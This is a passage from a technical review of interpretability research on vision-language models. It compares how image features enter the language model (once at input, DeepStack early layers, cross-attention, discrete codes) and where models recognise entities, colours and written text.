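Cohen's and Venhoff's teams kept only entities the model could name. This filter removes cases where the model clearly fails to recognize an entity, but not cases where it recognizes one only weakly. For example, a model might barely manage to name a politician from a blurred photograph but not represent her clearly enough to recall her birthplace.

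*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses a procedure that could help locate the failure. The model names the pictured entity, and a second prompt uses that name in the question. If the model then answers as well as it does when given the correct name, it recognised the entity well enough, and the failure lies between recognition and recall. The cause could still be something other than timing. For example, the identity may be encoded in a form that the early MLPs cannot use.

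A researcher could test whether timing is the problem by taking the VLM's own vectors from a layer where a probe can identify the entity and inserting them at different earlier layers. The settings should be chosen on a separate set of questions. If timing is the problem, the benefit should depend on whether the vectors reach the layers that recall facts. If weak recognition is the problem, the vectors should help little at any layer, and vectors from a clearer photograph of the same entity should help more.

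Using several photographs of each person would also remove a problem with Cohen and colleagues' comparison, in which the model had also learned more about the entities it identified early. Keeping the person and question the same holds this knowledge constant. If the model answers less accurately from photographs in which it identifies the person later, even when its confidence in the name is the same, the delay itself is probably the cause.

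## How model architecture changes the location

The layer at which a VLM can first recognise a glacier in an image depends partly on how the image enters the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the whole image enters once, before layer 1, as a sequence of image tokens. Other models add more image features at several early layers, use separate cross-attention layers through which text tokens attend to the image, or convert the image into discrete codes that they process like words.

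| How the image enters | Examples | What this means at a given layer |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the input | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 | Text tokens can attend to the image at any layer. Nothing new about the image arrives after the input, so replacing all the image tokens there replaces the whole picture. |
| At several early layers | Qwen3-VL | Text tokens can attend to the image at any layer, but the image tokens are incomplete until after layer 3. Replacing them at the input leaves part of the old picture in place. |
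| Through cross-attention layers | Llama-3.2-Vision, BLIP | The text can take in image information only at these layers, some of which come late. The language model has no image tokens to decode or patch. |
| As discrete codes | Chameleon, Emu3 | Text tokens can attend to the image at any layer, but the codes describe local detail, so the model's own layers have to work out what the picture shows. |

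### Image features at several early layers

A high-resolution picture can need thousands of image tokens, which makes the sequence long and slow to process. *DeepStack* (2024) proposed adding the extra detail to the existing tokens instead. Its 7-billion-parameter model takes in 576 image tokens from a small version of the picture, as LLaVA-1.5 does. It also makes four more sets of 576 from an enlarged version and adds one set after each of the first four layers:

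image tokens after layer i = output of layer i + extra features from set i

Each extra feature comes from about the same spot in the picture as the token that receives it. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, the model scored 39.1, compared with 28.1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding copies of the original tokens instead of the enlarged view did not improve a smaller model, so the gain came from the finer detail.

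The paper also tested inserting the image tokens at different layers of a 32-layer model. Inserting them anywhere before layer 8 made little difference, but inserting them past the midpoint caused a large drop in performance. This fits the knockout results for LLaVA, where the text tokens have most of the image information they need by about halfway through the model.

Qwen3-VL uses the same kind of connection for different content. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the image tokens at the first three layers of the language model. In LLaVA's encoder, words for colour and texture peaked well before the last layers, and object names then replaced them. Qwen3-VL's intermediate features might therefore matter most for questions about colour.

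In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers about an object's colour depend on the image features that enter at the input or on those added at later layers. They took 64 photographs and changed two objects in each, one at a time, from red to blue. They then put the blue object into only one of the two sets of features and asked for the object's colour. The table gives the share of answers that changed to blue.

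| Model | Only the input features show blue | Only the later features show blue |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepStack, 7B | 5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 0% |

Two models that share a design can therefore rely on opposite sets of features. The models also differ in what their later features contain, how those features reach the language model and how developers trained the models. Du and colleagues say they cannot tell which difference is responsible.

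Features that decide the answer in a conflict may also be unnecessary. When Du and colleagues set the later features to zero, accuracy on 1,838 questions about objects' attributes fell only from 79.5% to 77.9% for the original DeepStack model and from 72.5% to 72.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The balance also changes with image quality. In one test, Qwen3-VL-32B had to identify the direction of the stripes on a shape. Later features showing the wrong direction changed 20% of its answers when the input features came from a sharp image, and 81% when they came from a slightly blurred one. Without the conflict, the model answered every question correctly in both conditions, so the change could not be detected from its accuracy.

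Kachko and colleagues link the early mixing of image and text vectors in Qwen3-VL-8B to the added features. The finding that those features hardly affect the model's answers about colour weakens this explanation. The features could still change the geometry of the vectors without changing the answers, which could be tested by recounting the mixed regions with the features set to zero. DeepStack also probably doesn't cause Qwen3-VL's task-dependent routes, because Salazar and colleagues found the same pattern in InternVL3.5, where the image enters only once.

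### Cross-attention layers

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how Llama-3.2-Vision combines features from several layers of the vision encoder and uses them as keys and values in its cross-attention layers. Each text token then receives a weighted average of the image values:

new text vector = old text vector + sum over patches of (attention weight × image value)

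*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that cross-attention makes the exchange between image and text explicit and confines it to particular layers. The image features bypass the language model's layers, so they can't gradually come to resemble words as LLaVA's image tokens do. The text can still receive image information in late layers. In a 90-billion-parameter model with this design, Palacios and colleagues kept normal performance with only the cross-attention layers between 10 and 65 active. Repeated access to the image also complicates causal tracing, and it probably contributed to the late effects in BLIP.

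*Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that certain image features in the 11-billion-parameter version attract attention across successive cross-attention layers, regardless of the text token. These layers may be using the same parts of the image, but attention weights alone don't show what information each layer extracts.

Even when text tokens can attend to the image at every layer, a model may need that attention in only a few. In a test on nine benchmarks, *ViCA* (2026) blocked all attention from text to image, and performance fell by 53.8%. Keeping it in eight layers (0–1, 7–11 and 14) limited the loss to 6.5%. In a cross-attention design, developers make a similar selection in advance when they decide where to put the connections.

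### The end-of-image token in native multimodal models

Chameleon and Emu3 use a VQ-GAN, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, to replace each small region of an image with a code from a fixed list. The language model learns from scratch to predict the next item in the sequence, whether it is an image code or a piece of a word. An end-of-image token after the last code marks the switch to text.

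In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared these models with four VLMs built on existing language models: LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images. The released versions of Emu3 specialise in either generating images or understanding them, so the researchers fine-tuned the image-generating version to do both.

Researchers first measured the cosine similarity between image and text vectors at each layer, using 10,000 captioned photographs. In both sizes of Chameleon, the median stayed below 0.10 at every layer, so the two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles. In Emu3, the median started at about 0.2 and fell to 0. In LLaVA-OneVision, it also started at about 0.2 but rose to 0.5 in the late layers.

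Grouping the vectors into clusters gave a similar result. The researchers scored the clusters for homogeneity, where 1 means every cluster contains only image vectors or only text vectors. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 throughout, while LLaVA-OneVision fell from almost 1 to about 0.6. These scores are compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that photographs in Chameleon are closer to their own captions than to other captions.

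Some position must still pass the meaning of the picture to the text. Serra and colleagues looked for a position that receives a lot of attention from the text and also encodes what the picture shows. To test the second condition, they took 10,000 photographs of 100 kinds of animal and measured label overlap, which here is the share of a photograph's nearest neighbours that show the same kind of animal. Chance would give about 0.01.

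| | Chameleon-7B | Emu3 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text's attention to the image that goes to the end-of-image token | 40–50% in layers 2–6, then at least 15–20% in the second half | At least 30–40% after layer 10 | 10–20% up to layer 13, then under 10% |
| Label overlap at the end-of-image token | Above 0.4 after the first few layers | Above 0.25 after the first few layers | About 0.2, falling below 0.1 |
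| Label overlap at ordinary image tokens | Present early, fading after layer 10 | Present early, fading after layer 10 | Above 0.4 |

Only the end-of-image token in the two native models met both conditions. Using attention alone would have identified the last image token in Chameleon instead. That token received between 66% and 86% of the text's attention to the image in the middle and final layers, but its label overlap was near zero.

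### Blocking and replacing the end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues then blocked the text from attending to the end-of-image token at every layer. In a separate test, they blocked the text from attending to the image tokens but still let it attend to the end-of-image token. The table gives scores on VQAv2 questions and COCO captions, which use different scales.

| Model | Questions: intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions: intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
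|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

LLaVA-OneVision did not need its end-of-image token but failed completely without direct access to the image tokens. Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U also lost almost nothing without access to their end-of-image tokens. In Chameleon, by contrast, blocking this one token nearly eliminated its ability to write captions and halved its score on questions. The caption score of the larger Chameleon, with 34 billion parameters, fell from 0.47 to 0.01.

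The case is weaker for Emu3. Serra and colleagues say that its performance falls by roughly half across tasks, but that is true only for captioning. On VQAv2 questions, its performance fell by 16%, and it fell further when the image tokens were blocked. These questions are often about details that a single summary vector may not hold, so Emu3 may have to read them from the image tokens.

Chameleon also lost some performance when the text could not attend to the image tokens. Blocking only the last image token produced most of that loss, lowering the caption score from 0.48 to 0.32. Because this token receives so much attention, blocking it may disturb the computation without removing much information about the picture. The same could be true of the end-of-image token, so the knockouts alone can't establish what information it carries.

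Patching is better evidence. Serra and colleagues paired 20 kinds of animal, such as a flamingo with a great grey owl, and used 100 photographs of each. They took the end-of-image vector from a photograph of one animal, inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a photograph of the other, and had the model complete "This animal is a". At the best layers, the inserted animal's name became more probable than the pictured animal's in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The patch had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

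They also compared all the word probabilities with those for the inserted animal's own photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = sum over words of the smaller of the two probabilities

The patch's effect peaked at 0.86 in both Chameleon models and 0.70 in Emu3. It rose sharply only after a relative depth of about 0.3. If the end-of-image token is patched earlier, it can still collect information from the original picture in later layers, which would overwrite the patch. In Chameleon-7B, that depth is about layer 10, where the image tokens start to lose the animal's identity.

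In Janus, by contrast, the end-of-image token strongly encoded the animal in the image from the earliest layers, but blocking that token did not change the model's question-answering score, which stayed at 0.51.

### What causes the bottleneck

Serra and colleagues propose that three factors act together to separate image and text representations. A model that has to generate both images and text may keep them in different regions. Training from scratch may have a similar effect, because the model doesn't start from a space organised around text. VQ-GAN codes also describe local features rather than objects, so image tokens differ greatly in meaning from words.

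Generating both images and text is not enough to cause the bottleneck, since Janus and VILA-U do both without having one. Using discrete codes is not enough either, because VILA-U also uses them, though it builds them from features that already reflect meaning. Low performance can't explain the bottleneck, because Janus doesn't have one and scored the same on questions as Chameleon-7B.

The remaining possible causes are training from scratch and low-level codes, which occur together in Chameleon and Emu3 and in none of the other four models. Low-level codes could explain why the image tokens lose the animal's identity in later layers, because predicting the next code depends heavily on local detail. Training an existing text model on VQ-GAN codes, or training a model from scratch on features like CLIP's, would separate the two causes.

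None of the three factors makes the bottleneck permanent. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking the text from attending to the end-of-image token. Both models then performed almost as well without the token as with it, and their normal performance stayed about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples did not remove the bottleneck. The models can therefore learn to spread the transfer over many image tokens, though their original training did not lead them to.

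### Where models read text in pictures

In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) asked whether the way an image enters a VLM also determines where the model reads words in the image. They compared three sizes of Qwen3-VL with Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B, which take in the image only once.

They used photographs containing text and made a copy of each with the text painted out. At every layer, they subtracted the vectors for the copy from those for the original. Principal component analysis then gave the directions in which these differences varied most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction at layer 17 accounted for 72.9% of the variance. While the model answered questions about new photographs, they removed the main directions from every token at a chosen layer:

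new vector = old vector − sum over directions of (old vector · direction) × direction

As a control, they painted out areas without text. Removing the directions found this way lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

The table shows where removal did the most damage on three sets of questions. Each entry gives the relative depth, followed by the loss in percentage points in brackets. The researchers calculated the directions from EgoTextVQA and reused them for the other two sets.

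| Model | Image enters | EgoTextVQA (everyday scenes) | OCRBench (mixed text) | InfoVQA (infographics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | At several layers | 0.50 (69.6) | 0.83 (30.8) | 0.11 (22.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | At several layers | 0.93 (62.4) | 0.93 (20.0) | 0.93 (72.0) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Once | 0.25 (44.3) | 0.03 (4.0) | 0.31 (18.0) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Once | 0.06 (75.3) | 0.06 (69.0) | 0.49 (29.0) |

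Steinberg and Gal conclude that the bottleneck lies near the middle layers in DeepStack models and in the early layers of models where the image enters only once. They suggest that reading happens later in Qwen3-VL because its early layers are combining the added image features. Qwen3-VL-8B fits the conclusion about DeepStack models, since its most sensitive layer was 17 of 36. But sensitivity peaked near the output in the smallest Qwen3-VL, and on infographics the pattern reversed, with a peak in the early layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and the middle layers of InternVL.

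Removing the directions also affected other abilities. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions from layers 17 to 19 lowered text reading by 56.2 points but raised object-counting accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7%. Spatial reasoning fell by two points. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text normally interferes with counting. However, their counting results are inconsistent. When three directions were removed from layers 17 to 20, one table implies a gain of 2.1 points and another reports a loss of 3.5.

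In InternVL, removing a single direction at layer 2 lowered text reading by 68 points, spatial reasoning by 44.2 points (from 69.2% to 25.0%) and counting by 9.7 points (from 78.9% to 69.2%), so it seems to have damaged vision in general. Removing five directions from layers 19 to 22 lowered text reading by 73.2 points and changed the scores on the other three tests by less than four points each. Steinberg and Gal treat those layers as a control, but the damage there is much more specific to text than at layer 2. InternVL may therefore have a text-reading stage at a relative depth of 0.53 to 0.61, close to the one in Qwen3-VL-4B. It seems less concentrated than Qwen's, since removing the directions at layer 20 alone lowered text reading by only 20.6 points.

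The experiment by Du and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that DeepStack delays reading. They lowered the resolution of scanned documents for all image features in Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, which reduced the score by about 0.5. Restoring the resolution for only the features added at later layers recovered at most 0.03. For documents, these models depend mainly on the features that enter at the input, as InternVL does. The added features could still have influenced the layers at which reading developed during training.

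Steinberg and Gal changed every token at once, so their test shows the layers at which text information is vulnerable, but not where it passes from the image tokens to the words of the question. They propose monitoring those layers to catch malicious instructions hidden in pictures. Such a monitor would have to account for the location changing with the kind of image.

### Designs with little evidence

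In a February 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues called mechanistic analysis of cross-attention in text-generating VLMs an open area. Palacios and colleagues have since tested Llama-3.2-Vision and shown which layers need the image, but not which words receive the visual information or how it reaches the last token. Counterfactual patching of the text tokens between cross-attention layers could answer both questions.

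The evidence on native multimodal models is also narrow. Serra and colleagues did not test models trained from scratch on continuous image features, models that generate images by diffusion, or the flow of information from text to image. There is also little evidence on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. Steinberg and Gal tested none, and Du and colleagues included Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B only in their colour test, where it followed the input features, as the other Qwen3-VL models did.

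Almost all of these comparisons use existing models that differ in training data, language model and vision encoder as well as in how the image enters, so the effects of these differences are hard to separate. Krojer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by building nine models from the same few components, but in all nine the image enters once. A similar set in which only the entry point changes would show how much of the difference in location comes from the architecture.
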